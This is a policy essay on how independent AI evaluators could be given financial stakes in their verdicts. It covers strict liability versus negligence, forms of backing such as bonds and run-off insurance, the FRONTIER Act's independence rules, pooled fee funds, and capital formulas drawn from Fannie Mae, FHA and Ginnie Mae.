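The monitoring condition depends on the evaluator losing money when it gets a verdict wrong, but a victim may never be able to prove the error. *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* (Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan) separates this problem from insolvency, though earlier economists had often treated the two as one. More capital ensures that a firm can pay a proven claim, but doesn't make the claim easier to prove. If only one wrong verdict in ten leads to a payment, the stake has to be ten times as large to have the same effect.

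Few evaluators could afford that, so it would be better to catch more mistakes. A supervisor could repeat a sample of the evaluator's tests and charge it for careless errors before any harm occurred. The developer would have to keep the version of the model that the evaluator examined and let the supervisor use it. Repeating the work would be more effective for a hacking test than for a judgement about whether a developer's managers take safety seriously.

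Harm can also take years to appear, and the evaluator may have spent its money by then. Shavell mentions that firms can sometimes shield their assets from liability, which an evaluator could do quite easily by paying out its profits in bonuses every year. A rule could prevent this by keeping the money out of the evaluator's control for a set period after each verdict. That wouldn't help much if the people who did the work had left the firm, since they would no longer care much about its losses. Holding back part of their pay for the same period might help, but could also make scarce technical staff harder to hire.

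An evaluator that is nearly insolvent has little left to lose, so it might accept any job that pays and do as little work as possible. In Shavell's 1986 model, a firm with very few assets takes no care under strict liability. A single large claim could put a previously careful evaluator in this position. The best remedy is to stop the firm from taking new work while it still has a reasonable amount of money left, which requires a supervisor that checks its finances often. Having someone else hold the stake also helps, as long as earlier claims haven't used it up.

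A large stake could instead make an evaluator too cautious. Passing a dangerous model could cost it a lot of money, but failing a safe one might cost it nothing, because nobody finds out what the model would have done. In the extreme case, it would fail every model. Negligence rules reduce this incentive, since an evaluator that did the required work owes nothing even if a model it passed later causes harm. A supervisor could also review some of the failures and charge the evaluator for those it couldn't justify. I expect some excess caution to remain, and whether that is acceptable depends on how dangerous the models are.

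The developer's business may also be worth more to the evaluator than the evaluator's stake, *S*. Suppose the evaluator finds a serious fault but expects to lose future profits of *F* if it reports the fault. Keeping quiet increases its chance of losing the stake by *d*, so it has a financial reason to report the fault only if *S* × *d* is greater than *F*. If the developer is its main client, *F* could be most of its future income.

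Raising *S* high enough to outweigh this could exclude everyone but the largest accounting firms, which may want to sell the developer other services. Reducing *F* is probably easier, either by having the state assign evaluators to developers or by paying evaluators from a common pool. Backing would still be necessary, because an evaluator that doesn't need to please the developer can still be lazy.

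### Should evaluators face strict liability?

In finance, doubts about reputation led some legal scholars to argue that gatekeepers should compensate investors for a client's misconduct even when the gatekeepers had not been careless. Langenbucher cites Frank Partnoy as a leading advocate of this rule, known as strict liability, with modifications such as caps on what the gatekeeper would pay. John Coffee criticised Partnoy's proposal and offered a modified version. Langenbucher also cites Coffee among those who would keep negligence as the standard and supplement it with governance and public oversight.

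The case for strict liability is that courts would no longer have to decide what a reasonable gatekeeper would have done, and a client and its gatekeeper couldn't agree to waive investors' claims. Gatekeepers would also charge riskier clients more, which might drive the worst ones out of the market.

This last benefit disappears if gatekeepers can't tell which clients are risky. They would then have to charge every client for the average risk, which might drive the honest ones away. Critics also argue that auditors lack the investigative powers to find every fraud and could face more claims than any insurer would cover. Neither the United States nor Germany made auditors strictly liable to investors, even after the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard.

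Langenbucher thinks strict liability would suit AI gatekeepers even less. AI laws are new and often vague, which makes lawsuits hard to predict and insurance expensive. An evaluator usually sees too little to judge a whole system, so it may not be the party that can prevent harm at the lowest cost. The public may still read a narrow certificate as approval of the entire product. She also expects fear of liability to make evaluators demand more than the law requires. She would instead have evaluators disclose their methods and results, and use accreditation and independence rules to ensure quality.

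Her point about access is the most persuasive, because charging an evaluator for missing something the developer withheld wouldn't make it more careful. But this objection is weaker when the evaluator has more access. METR's embedded team at Anthropic could reasonably be held responsible for more than an evaluator that sees only a model's replies.

The vagueness of AI law is a weaker reason to prefer negligence, because a court applying a negligence rule also has to decide what a competent evaluator would have done. Strict liability is meant to avoid that question. Langenbucher describes how courts in Germany and France reached opposite conclusions about whether the same certifier had been careless over the same faulty breast implants.

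Strict liability still needs a definition of a wrong verdict. That is hard to write when the verdict is that a hiring system is "fair", a term Langenbucher uses to show how unsettled the field is. It should be easier when the verdict is that a model can't carry out a particular kind of cyberattack.

Several of her objections are also weaker if the law caps the evaluator's liability. The monitoring condition requires a stake of a certain size, which can be much smaller than the full harm, and an insurer can price a fixed sum more easily than an open-ended one. But a cap doesn't solve the problems of access and excess caution. One compromise would be to charge an evaluator a fixed sum if it missed something that the required tests would have found had they been done properly on the evidence it had. This would encourage careful work without making the evaluator pay for every disaster, but victims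 would have to recover most of their losses from someone else.

The answer may also differ between evaluators. NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, suggested in *Earned Trust through AI System Assurance* (2024) that independent evaluation might need both exposure to liability, perhaps for auditors, and protection from it, perhaps for researchers. An IVO that charges for a verdict with legal effect looks like an auditor, and an academic who publishes test results for free looks like a researcher. METR is harder to place because it takes no fee, yet companies and governments increasingly rely on its work.

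## What form should the backing take?

Backing should cost an evaluator money when its work is careless, and it should still be available to pay valid claims, perhaps years after the evaluator has closed. Most forms of backing do one of these much better than the other, so the best rule is probably to require both a deposit that the evaluator can lose and insurance that remains in force after the firm is gone.

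Suppose a business wins $4 million from an evaluator that owns $2 million. If the evaluator has only its capital, the business gets $2 million and the evaluator goes bankrupt. If the evaluator has $5 million of professional indemnity insurance with a $100,000 excess, the business gets the full $4 million. The evaluator pays the first $100,000, and its premiums probably rise afterwards. A $5 million surety bond would also pay the business in full, but the surety could then pursue the evaluator for the $4 million and take all it owns.

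The bond looks best on both counts, but it is hard to get, because a surety expects the evaluator to reimburse it for any claims it pays. The surety would probably ask for collateral from an evaluator that has $2 million, or refuse to write such a large bond.

| Form | Who pays first | Who may claim | What triggers payment | Does the evaluator feel the loss? | If the evaluator closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
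| Own capital | The evaluator | Anyone it owes, including its landlord | A judgment, settlement or ordinary bill | Yes, up to everything it owns | Creditors share what is left |
| Surety bond | The surety | The beneficiary named in the bond | Breach of the duty in the bond | Yes, if the surety can recover the money | Past work stays covered for the bond's claim period |
| Professional indemnity insurance | The evaluator up to the excess, then the insurer | The evaluator, for what it owes others | Usually a claim made while the policy runs | Only the excess and higher premiums | Cover stops unless someone has bought an extension |
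| Letter of credit or escrow | A bank or escrow agent | The named beneficiary | Documents that meet the agreed terms | Yes; the money is the evaluator's own or the bank recovers it | The money is available until the expiry date |
| Forfeitable fees | The evaluator, from fees that someone else holds | Whoever the rule names, such as a regulator | A finding of careless work | Yes, up to the amount held | The money stays until the holding period ends |
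| Parent's guarantee | The parent, if the evaluator doesn't pay | The named beneficiary | The evaluator's failure to pay | Indirectly, through its parent | Cover lasts as long as the parent can pay |
| Mutual fund | The fund, above any excess | Members, or people with claims against them | A valid claim under the fund's rules | Partly; the other members share it | Cover lasts while enough members contribute |
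| Public backstop | The private layer, then the government | Victims that the law names | Losses above a set amount | Not above the private layer | The government still pays |

A letter of credit is a bank's promise to pay when the beneficiary presents certain documents. The bank doesn't investigate whether the evaluator was at fault, so payment is quick. But the bank will usually want collateral, so a small evaluator ties up nearly as much money as it would in escrow, where a neutral party holds cash. A supervisor would also have to confirm each letter with the bank that supposedly issued it, as the Vesttoo case, discussed later, shows.

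A guarantee from a parent company would suit Faculty, whose parent is Accenture. METR has no parent, so a rule that accepted only such guarantees would exclude it and leave the market to large consulting groups.

Mutual insurance has a better precedent. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) reports that many of the largest American law firms insure one another through mutuals even though they compete, and suggests that AI companies might do the same if the law made them share liability for each other's catastrophes. Members who share losses have a reason to check each other's work. An evaluators' mutual would be more fragile, though, because it would have few members, and if they missed the same problem, most of them could face claims just when the fund needed them to pay in more.

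A public backstop covers losses too large for any private fund. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion, many limited terrorism cover or stopped selling it, and the US government had to provide subsidised insurance (Trout 2026, *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*). For AI, Trout (2024) proposed a compulsory disaster insurance programme in which developers pay a fee for each large training run. A fee on developers wouldn't make evaluators more careful, so a private layer beneath the backstop would have to do that.

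Catastrophe bonds could supply some of the same money from private investors. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes a version in which investors put cash into a separate company in advance and lose it if a defined AI catastrophe happens. The cash is safe from the developer's bankruptcy. However, the trigger may not match the damage, a problem that *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) illustrates with the CrowdStrike computer outage.

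### Claims that arrive after the evaluator has closed

Professional indemnity insurance is usually "claims-made", meaning that a claim falls under the policy in force when someone makes it, even if the mistake happened years earlier. This works well for a firm that stays in business and renews every year.

Suppose an evaluator passes a model in 2027 and closes at the end of 2028. In 2030, criminals shut down a hospital's computers using an ability of the model's that the evaluator missed, and the hospital sues in 2031. The evaluator's 2027 policy pays nothing, because nobody made a claim in 2027, and there is no 2031 policy. An "occurrence" policy, the usual kind for accidents, generally covers damage that happens while the policy runs, whenever the victim sues. It probably wouldn't help the hospital either, because the damage happened after the evaluator closed.

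The hospital's claim would be covered only if the evaluator had bought run-off cover, also called tail cover, which extends a claims-made policy to later claims about earlier work. Firms normally buy it when they close, often with a single large payment that a failing evaluator may not be able to afford. A regulator could instead make the evaluator pay for run-off cover in advance, or use the evaluator's deposit to buy it.

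The FRONTIER Act's record-keeping rules give some guidance on how long the cover should last. The U.S. House of Representatives' text would make IVOs keep their reports and supporting material for at least five years. Developers would have to keep the report from the separate yearly audit of their safety framework for as long as they deploy a model, plus five years. If the cover ended sooner, victims would have evidence of a mistake but nobody to compensate them. Five years might still be too short for a model whose developer has published its weights (the numbers that make it work), since anyone with a copy can go on using it.

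Run-off cover also needs a high enough limit. Many policies have one limit for all claims and deduct legal costs from it, so a long dispute with the first claimant can leave little for the second.

The wording of an insurance policy also matters. According to Brundage and colleagues, some insurers have begun moving to exclude AI-related harm from their policies. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that brokers expect existing policies to cover most AI losses seen so far, but warns that this could change quickly if exclusions spread. A broad AI exclusion would make an AI evaluator's policy almost worthless. A licensing rule should therefore require the regulator to read the policy itself, since a certificate may show only the amount of cover and not the exclusion.

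### Would a stake breach the independence rules?

Section 4(c) of the FRONTIER Act, which governs the yearly framework audit, would bar a developer from hiring an auditor if either had "a financial interest in the other". The bill's definitions do not cover "financial interest". The developer also could not make any payment, or its amount, depend on the audit's results.

The first rule would probably allow a loss share that the auditor owes to victims or the government. A financial interest more naturally means something like shares or a loan, and an auditor that owes part of a loss to these parties gains nothing when the developer's value rises. A very broad reading would forbid any loss share, because the auditor's finances would depend on how the developer's models behave. But that reading would also forbid ordinary liability for negligence, which the sponsors are very unlikely to have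 meant to ban. A loss share owed to the developer would be riskier, because a developer with a large claim against its auditor could offer to drop it in return for a gentler report.

An auditor could break the rule by accident if it kept its capital reserve in an ordinary stock-market fund, because it would then own a little of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Keeping the reserve in government bonds avoids the problem.

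Forfeitable fees need more care. Suppose a developer pays $1 million for an audit but holds back $300,000 for three years, and the auditor loses that money if the developer is later found to have broken its framework in a way the audit missed. An auditor that reports serious violations is sure to receive the full $1 million, while one that reports compliance risks losing $300,000. The auditor's fee therefore depends on its findings, under a condition set by the developer, so the arrangement looks like a breach.

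A different design would probably comply. The developer would pay the whole fee at the start, with $300,000 going to an escrow agent. Whether its report was favourable or not, the auditor would lose that money only if a regulator found it had skipped required work, and the developer would never get the money back. Section 4(c) restricts the terms on which a developer pays, so a forfeiture imposed on the auditor by regulation is easier to defend than one in the developer's contract.

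The Under Secretary of Commerce would write different rules for IVOs. The person who signs an IVO's report would have to certify that the IVO has no conflict of interest under those rules, and the Under Secretary could state in them that required backing is not a conflict. The bill's immunity for IVOs applies to "claims for loss", so it might not prevent an IVO from forfeiting a deposit to the government for skipped work.

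An insurer would find section 4(c) harder to satisfy. An insurer that audited a developer it also insured would normally charge a higher premium after a bad audit, so the developer's payments to it would depend on the result. Under this bill, insurers could probably check developers for their own purposes but not act as the developers' official auditors.

### Requiring developers to insure

The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects to letting developers choose and pay their own independent verification organizations (IVOs). It proposes compulsory liability insurance for developers instead, so that whoever assesses the risk has its own capital at stake. An insurer loses money on claims if it underestimates a developer's risk, and may lose the customer to a competitor if it overestimates it. Evaluators could still do the testing, but they would work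 for insurers, which want accurate results.

The Institute had already defended liability in its comments on California's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025). It argued that liability grows automatically with the risk and lets companies choose the safeguards, as they often know which ones are cost-effective.

This proposal has a practical advantage over backing for evaluators. Insurers already have to hold capital by law. The FRONTIER Act's immunity also protects IVOs but not developers, so a developer's insurer would still have claims to pay after a catastrophe. The advantage shrinks if a certificate makes it harder to sue the developer, as the Institute says Connecticut's pilot would, because the insurer then has less to lose from a bad assessment.

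*The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) raises the most detailed objections, based on insurance against cyberattacks. Insurers had little data on attacks because most victims didn't disclose them, and after an unexpected surge of ransomware in 2019 and 2020, they doubled or tripled many premiums. They assessed customers mainly by questionnaire and set most premiums by revenue or industry, so better security often didn't lower a customer's premium. Insurers also brought in lawyers early to keep damaging information out of lawsuits, which reduced what customers owed but didn't prevent further attacks.

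Trout, who works for an AI insurance company but finished this research before joining it, is more hopeful. Insurers can test AI systems directly and fairly cheaply, and cyber insurers now scan their customers' systems continuously. Even crudely set premiums rise as a company does more, which discourages some risk-taking. Trout's best example is nuclear power. With very little data, insurers in the 1970s estimated the chance of a serious incident at about one in 400 for each year a reactor ran, which proved roughly right. A government report had put it at one in 20,000.

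The nuclear example shows that insurers can price a rare disaster without a long record of losses, but it is weaker evidence that they can price AI risks, because models change much faster than reactors. A bigger worry is whether insurers will get enough access to assess the risk. Schwarcz and Wolff expect brokers and customers to press for light checks, and an insurer that asks too many questions can lose business to one that asks fewer. Compulsory insurance wouldn't remove that pressure, so the law would also have to give insurers a right to inspect.

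There may also not be enough insurance available. Trout reports that OpenAI and Anthropic already can't get enough cover. Large companies can insure themselves through a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent, as Google and Microsoft do. But a developer that met the requirement this way would again be assessing itself. Trout prefers a mutual insurer owned by the AI companies and, if that fails, a pool in which the government more or less forces insurers to take part.

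Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* favours the smaller fix of government-licensed evaluators with rules to protect their financial independence. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification organisations, criticises OpenAI for proposing that developers retain their own auditors. Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, doubts that licensing is enough. Credit rating agencies had government approval before the 2008 crisis, but any penalty for bad ratings was a decade away and too small to threaten them. Scholl's point strengthens the case for a deposit, because an evaluator hands it over before starting work.

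### Firms that both test and insure AI

Combining inspection with insurance is an old idea. After a boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs formed an association to inspect and insure boilers. It became the first of the German inspection companies known as TÜV (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*).

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), Trout's employer, sells AI vendors an audit against its own standard, AIUC-1, and an insurance policy. Its founder, Rune Kvist, told Fortune (2025) that systems that pass could get better insurance terms, much as drivers with airbags do. According to the newsletter Why You Should Join, the policies have limits of up to $50 million and cover risks including false outputs, data leaks, intellectual property claims and failures when an AI agent uses a tool. ElevenLabs,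 which makes AI voice agents, was the first customer to get a policy, according to InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. Certification involves more than 5,000 simulated attacks.

The newsletter calls the policy "carrier-backed", meaning that an insurance company pays the claims. AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests and issues the certificate, so a lenient test could help it sell policies whose losses fall mostly on the insurer. AIUC's founders argue that losses on agents they certified would hurt them directly. How much AIUC would lose depends on its contract with the insurer, for example, whether it must return commission after heavy claims.

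Armilla sells liability insurance to businesses that use AI and performance warranties to companies that sell it. *What It Will Take to Fix the AI Assurance Market* (Wahl, 2026), an article on Armilla's website, argues that AI insurance should distinguish well-run customers from badly run ones, but it gives no limits or exclusions and doesn't name the insurer. Two anonymous trade websites, AgentInsured and Future Proof, provide some of these details, which need checking against an actual policy. AgentInsured's *Armilla and the Lloyd's Coverholder Model* describes Armilla as a coverholder, a firm that can approve insurance on behalf of syndicates at Lloyd's of London. The syndicates pay claims from their capital, and the coverholder earns a commission. Future Proof puts Armilla's limit at $25 million per occurrence.

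Munich Re is different because it is one of the world's largest reinsurers and can carry the risk itself. Its aiSure product, which Future Proof dates to 2018, pays according to measured performance, so no adjuster has to assess the loss. A similar trigger might work for some evaluators. If an evaluator finds that a model succeeds at a certain attack less than 1% of the time, someone can check by repeating the test. Munich Re's subsidiary HSB sells a separate policy to small businesses for injuries, property damage and advertising claims caused by AI, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. That policy would not cover a developer's lost sales after a wrong verdict.

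These products insure companies that sell or use AI, but an evaluator would need a policy that covers its own mistakes. The coverage limits are also small compared with the harm that worries governments. AIUC's $50 million limit is a twentieth of the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion threshold for catastrophic property damage.

### A common pool for evaluators' fees

A pooled fund would choose and pay evaluators, instead of leaving that to developers or insurers. In 2025, Koivula and Tlaie suggested that leading AI companies each contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI to such a fund, or roughly $10 million to $50 million.

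That plan relied on companies volunteering, whereas Kalkar and colleagues want a law that makes companies pay in advance, on a sliding scale. One body would decide which IVOs qualify, and a separately governed administrator would choose an IVO for each job and pay it. A developer could challenge the choice by documenting a conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but could not pick a replacement.

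The administrator would pay in stages, for example after the IVO had collected its data and again when it delivered its final assessment. Payment would depend on whether qualified people had followed the approved plan, and an IVO would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more faults. A similar test would keep forfeitable fees within section 4(c). Congress would have to change the FRONTIER Act to use a pool, because the bill as written has the developer retain its own auditor.

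Kalkar and colleagues divide the money into five accounts. The main one pays for assessments, and a protected reserve covers repeat tests and incident response. The other three pay for shared methods and new entrants, public reporting, and administration. None compensates victims. The closest thing to a loss share is a rule that an IVO whose conclusions lack support must pay for the extra analysis or testing. That could be a real cost to a small IVO, but it is limited to the price of redoing the work.

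The pool could still be a convenient place to hold backing. The administrator could keep the last payment for each job in escrow until the period for reviewing the work had ended, and it could buy run-off insurance for all the IVOs together, so that cover continued when one of them closed. Congress could also add a sixth account for victims. Developers' fees would fund that account, however, so a careless IVO would lose nothing from a payout unless the administrator could recover some of the money from that IVO's escrow.

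## How much capital is enough?

The right amount depends on what the money is for. A few million dollars could make an evaluator careful, provided that someone checks its work. Paying every claim could take hundreds of millions, which few evaluators could raise. American mortgage programmes mostly use a simpler method, a fixed minimum plus a percentage of the firm's business, but it only works if someone knows roughly what the percentage should be. The figures for mortgage firms are real, but the examples for AI evaluators below use invented numbers because evaluators don't yet have a history of claims.

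### Making careful work worthwhile

Suppose an evaluator can do either a basic assessment or a thorough one that costs $1 million more. One system in ten has a serious defect, and four in ten missed defects lead to a claim the evaluator has to pay.

| | Basic work | Thorough work |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the system has a serious defect | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that the evaluator misses the defect | 50% | 20% |
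| Chance that a miss leads to a paid claim | 40% | 40% |
| Chance of losing the stake (the three multiplied together) | 2% | 0.8% |

Under the monitoring condition, the stake has to be at least the extra cost of careful work divided by the difference that careful work makes to the chance of losing the stake:

$1 million ÷ (0.02 − 0.008) = $83.3 million.

The stake has to be very large relative to a $1 million assessment because an evaluator that cuts corners gets away with it 98% of the time. A careful evaluator would still lose the stake in one assessment out of 125. It would have to add the average loss, about $670,000 per assessment, to its fee.

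The calculation also assumes that a claim takes the whole stake. If a typical claim were $50 million, thorough work would save the evaluator only $600,000 on average, which is less than the work costs. The evaluator would then have a reason to skimp no matter how much capital it held.

Now suppose a supervisor repeats one in five assessments, chosen at random (re-performance), and always recognises skimped work. An evaluator caught skimping forfeits its stake, even if the model never causes harm.

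An evaluator that does basic work now keeps its stake only if it avoids both a claim and a check. The chance of that is 0.98 × 0.80, or 78.4%, so it loses the stake 21.6% of the time. A careful evaluator still loses it 0.8% of the time. The required stake becomes

$1 million ÷ (0.216 − 0.008) = $4.8 million.

A careful evaluator's average loss falls to about $38,000 per assessment. The supervisor can also choose other combinations of checks and money:

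| Share of assessments checked | Stake needed |
|---|---|
| None | $83.3 million |
| 5% | $16.4 million |
| 10% | $9.1 million |
| 20% | $4.8 million |
| 50% | $2.0 million |

The first few checks reduce the required stake the most. If each check costs $2 million, checking 20% of assessments adds $400,000 to the average cost of an assessment. Raising the share to half would add another $600,000 but reduce the stake by only $2.8 million more. That probably isn't worth it, since tying up $2.8 million might cost an evaluator $140,000 a year.

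Checks also make the required stake depend much less on numbers that nobody knows. If only one system in a hundred had a serious defect, the stake would rise tenfold to $833 million without checks, but only from $4.8 million to $5.0 million with 20% of assessments checked. If victims couldn't sue at all, as would be true after most catastrophes under the FRONTIER Act, claims would do nothing to encourage care, but checks would still work with a stake of $5 million.

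The result is more sensitive to how good the checks are. If the supervisor recognises skimped work only half the time, checking 20% of assessments has the same effect as perfectly checking 10%, so the stake rises to $9.1 million. If the supervisor instead wrongly condemned one in twenty of the careful assessments it checked, the stake would rise only to about $5 million. But a careful evaluator's average loss would more than double, to about $90,000 per assessment, so evaluators would need a way to appeal.

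#### Counting the licence

An evaluator's stake also includes the future profits it would lose with its licence. Suppose the licence brings in $500,000 of profit a year and the evaluator values next year's money at 10% less than this year's. If it expects to stay in business indefinitely, the licence is worth about $5 million to it. That is more than the $4.8 million it needs to have at stake, so in theory it would need no deposit.

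In practice, I would give the licence much less credit than that. An evaluator that plans to leave the business in two years values the same licence at less than $900,000, so it would need a deposit of about $3.9 million, and a supervisor can't see its plans. The licence also provides an incentive only if the evaluator expects to lose it after a failed check. A government that has licensed three IVOs and requires developers to hire one might hesitate to close any of them. If the evaluator thinks it has an even chance of losing its licence, the incentive is about half as strong.

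#### Ten assessments and one deposit

These figures are for one assessment. An evaluator that does ten a year could save $10 million by skimping on all ten, so a single $4.8 million deposit wouldn't deter it.

Suppose the supervisor checks each of the ten assessments with a 20% chance and takes the whole deposit if any of them fails. An evaluator that skimped on all ten would lose its deposit about 91% of the time, compared with 8% for one that was always careful. To deter skimping, the deposit has to be at least $10 million ÷ (0.912 − 0.077), or about $12 million. That is more than one assessment requires but much less than ten times that amount, because an evaluator that skimps more often is also more likely to get caught.

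### Having enough to pay claims

A deposit large enough to make an evaluator careful may still be far too small to compensate victims, since careful evaluators also make mistakes. To calculate how much money is needed for claims, a regulator must choose how often it will accept the money running out. A 99.5% standard, for example, requires enough to pay all claims in 199 years out of 200.

Suppose an evaluator has ten certificates in force, each with a 2% chance per year of leading to a $50 million claim. Claims cost $10 million a year on average, but the amount needed to meet the standard depends on whether they are independent, meaning that one claim doesn't make another more likely. In the opposite case, the evaluator used the same flawed method on all ten systems, and either all ten claims arrive or none do.

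| Total claims in a year | Chance if claims are independent | Chance if one flaw causes all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 81.7% | 98% |
| $50 million | 16.7% | 0% |
| $100 million | 1.5% | 0% |
| $150 million or more | 0.09% | 2% (always $500 million) |

If claims are independent, $50 million is enough 98.4% of the time and $100 million is enough 99.9%, so the evaluator needs $100 million to meet the 99.5% standard. If one flaw causes all the claims, it needs $500 million, even though the risk of each certificate and the average yearly cost are the same.

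The truth is probably somewhere in between, so a small change in the shared risk can greatly change the capital required. Suppose each certificate still has a 2% risk, but a small part of it comes from a flaw that would affect all ten. If that flaw has a 0.4% chance of causing claims each year, the evaluator still needs only $100 million. If the chance is 0.6%, the evaluator needs $500 million. A few years of data on AI evaluation would not be enough to distinguish these two cases.

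A lower standard doesn't solve this. With the shared flaw, an evaluator with no money would meet a 98% standard, because it would face no claims in 98 years out of 100. A regulator that looked only at how often an evaluator could meet its obligations would miss that this one couldn't pay any claim it did face.

An evaluator needs more capital when claims can take years to arrive. If the evaluator issues ten certificates a year and each can lead to a claim for three years, it is exposed to claims on 30 certificates at any time. If those claims are independent, it would need $150 million, only 50% more than before, because losses are more predictable across a larger group of unrelated risks. If all 30 certificates shared a flaw, it would need $1.5 billion.

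### A minimum plus a percentage of business

The mortgage programmes avoid most of this calculation by using a formula. Fannie Mae, a government-sponsored company that buys and guarantees mortgages, lets approved lenders make loans on blocks of flats and share the losses with it. Its *Acceptable Net Worth and Lender Liquidity Requirements* (2024) sets out what these lenders must hold. Walker & Dunlop, a large lender in the programme, says in its accounts that Fannie Mae can end its authority to service loans if its finances can't support its obligations.

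The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), part of the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), insures mortgages. HUD's *Revision of Investing Lenders and Investing Mortgagees Requirements* (2024) gives the minimum capital for FHA lenders, and HUD's *Federal Housing Administration* (2010) explains the reasons for it. Ginnie Mae, a government corporation, guarantees securities that private firms issue against government-backed mortgages. Its *Issuer Eligibility Requirements Fact Sheet* covers those issuers.

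Private mortgage insurers pay part of the loss when a borrower defaults. Fannie Mae (2018) sets the conditions they must meet to insure its loans. Fannie Mae coordinates the asset rules with Freddie Mac, whose *Private Mortgage Insurer Eligibility Requirements Guidance 2024-01* (2024) explains the purpose of those rules.

| Firms | Minimum net worth or assets | Liquidity rule | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
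| Fannie Mae's delegated multifamily lenders | The greater of $7.5 million or $2.5 million plus 1% of the first $500 million of loans serviced, 0.75% of the next $500 million and 0.5% of the rest | $0.5 million plus up to 0.1% of loan balances, and a separate restricted reserve that depends on each loan's risk and loss share | The lender must be able to support its obligations |
| FHA lenders, under HUD's rule | $1 million plus 1% of yearly volume above $25 million, up to $2.5 million | 20% of the required net worth | A stable lender protects FHA's insurance funds, and the old minimum dated from 1993 |
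| Ginnie Mae's single-family issuers | $2.5 million plus 0.35% of Ginnie Mae balances and 0.25% of other single-family loans serviced; non-bank issuers must also meet a 6% risk-based capital ratio | 0.1% of Ginnie Mae balances and 0.035% to 0.07% of other loans, with more for larger issuers | Issuers must pay investors on time even if borrowers don't pay |
| Private mortgage insurers approved by Fannie Mae | The greater of $400 million or an amount based on the risk of the insured loans | Only assets readily available to pay claims count | The insurer must be able to pay claims in a stress scenario |

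Multifamily lenders that originate FHA loans but don't service them add 0.5% of volume instead of 1%. The minimum for Fannie Mae's lenders also includes 0.2% of any Fannie Mae loans they service outside the loss-sharing programme.

These reasons explain why the firms need capital but do little to explain why the rate is 1% rather than 2%. HUD's 2010 rule has the most detailed public argument about the amount. HUD had proposed raising the minimum from $250,000 to $2.5 million for every lender. Most commenters on the amount accepted $1 million, but many thought $2.5 million would leave only the largest institutions. HUD settled on $1 million plus 1% of volume, with a maximum of $2.5 million, and gave small firms a slower transition.

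Some commenters also said that nobody had shown a link between a lender's net worth and the quality of its loans. HUD didn't offer evidence of one. It agreed that small lenders with less capital "can and do originate quality loans", but argued that good procedures alone don't guarantee that a firm will survive. This is a reasonable argument for having enough capital to stay in business, but it doesn't show that more capital makes a lender more careful. The FHA rule therefore isn't evidence that capital would make AI evaluators more careful.

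The FHA rule also differs from the others because of its $2.5 million maximum. A lender reaches the maximum with $175 million of FHA business a year, and a lender with $10 billion needs the same amount, or 0.025% of its volume. The rule is therefore better understood as an entry requirement than as a way to pay for losses. HUD kept the 2010 figures when it restated the rule in 2024, so inflation has been eroding the requirement again. A regulator of AI evaluators should tie any fixed amount to inflation from the start.

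#### How the percentages reflect risk

In Fannie Mae's example, a lender with $1.3 billion of loss-sharing loans, $100 million of them at a reduced loss share, and $200 million of other loans needs at least $13.075 million in capital, a little under 0.9% of its total loans. Walker & Dunlop, one of the largest lenders, needed $350.4 million at the end of 2025 and held about $1 billion.

The falling percentages make sense if loans mostly default for unrelated reasons, just as tripling the number of independent AI certificates raised the requirement by only half. They would make less sense for an evaluator that uses one method for everything, because its largest risk is a flaw shared across its certificates, and the resulting losses grow in proportion to the number of certificates.

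Fannie Mae also lowers the requirement when a lender carries less of the loss, but not in proportion. Above the first $1 billion, a loan with full loss sharing adds 0.5% of its balance to the minimum. A loan with a quarter of that share adds 0.275%, more than half as much. A firm that carries less risk still needs money to operate. An evaluator with a small loss share would still need enough to finish the assessments it had begun.

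The restricted reserve works more like a deposit. In Fannie Mae's example, a lender that carries half the usual loss share on a $10 million loan has to set aside $37,500. That would be little help if this one loan went badly wrong, but the lender sets money aside for each of its many loans. An evaluator with five clients can't spread its losses in the same way.

How much capital a firm needs can depend on what it has promised. Ginnie Mae, which imposes a risk-based capital ratio, requires its issuers to advance payments to investors for as long as a mortgage stays in the security. Firms that service loans for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac generally don't have to advance payments for more than four months, and their regulator doesn't impose such a ratio. An evaluator that promised only to pay for repeating a faulty assessment would likewise need much less capital than one that promised to compensate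 everyone a model injured.

#### Which assets count

A net worth rule is easy to satisfy on paper if it counts assets that are hard to sell. Fannie Mae therefore excludes goodwill, most other intangible assets, money owed by affiliated companies and anything else whose value it considers questionable. For the restricted reserve, it counts cash at full value, US government bonds at 97% of their value and the kind of mortgage securities it issues at 96%.

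An evaluator's most valuable assets are probably its staff, its software and its reputation. Fannie Mae's definition of acceptable net worth would exclude most of their value, so a software company that looked rich on its balance sheet could have very little acceptable net worth. A grant that a non-profit could spend only on research shouldn't count either, since the money couldn't be used to pay a claim.

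Some assets lose value just when a firm needs them. Mortgage servicing rights, which entitle a firm to collect payments on a loan for a fee, can fall sharply in value, and firms often borrow against them. Ginnie Mae therefore counts each dollar of these rights as $2.50 of assets when it calculates the risk-based ratio. An issuer needs $1.5 million of capital to hold $10 million of these rights, but none to hold $10 million in cash. An evaluator that kept its reserve in technology shares would have the same problem, since an AI disaster could lead to claims against it and reduce the value of its shares at the same time.

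Fannie Mae also excludes future premiums from the assets that mortgage insurers can count. Regulators could sensibly treat the value of an evaluator's licence the same way, because it depends on future income. The prospect of that income can encourage an evaluator to be careful, but it can't compensate victims if the firm closes before earning it.

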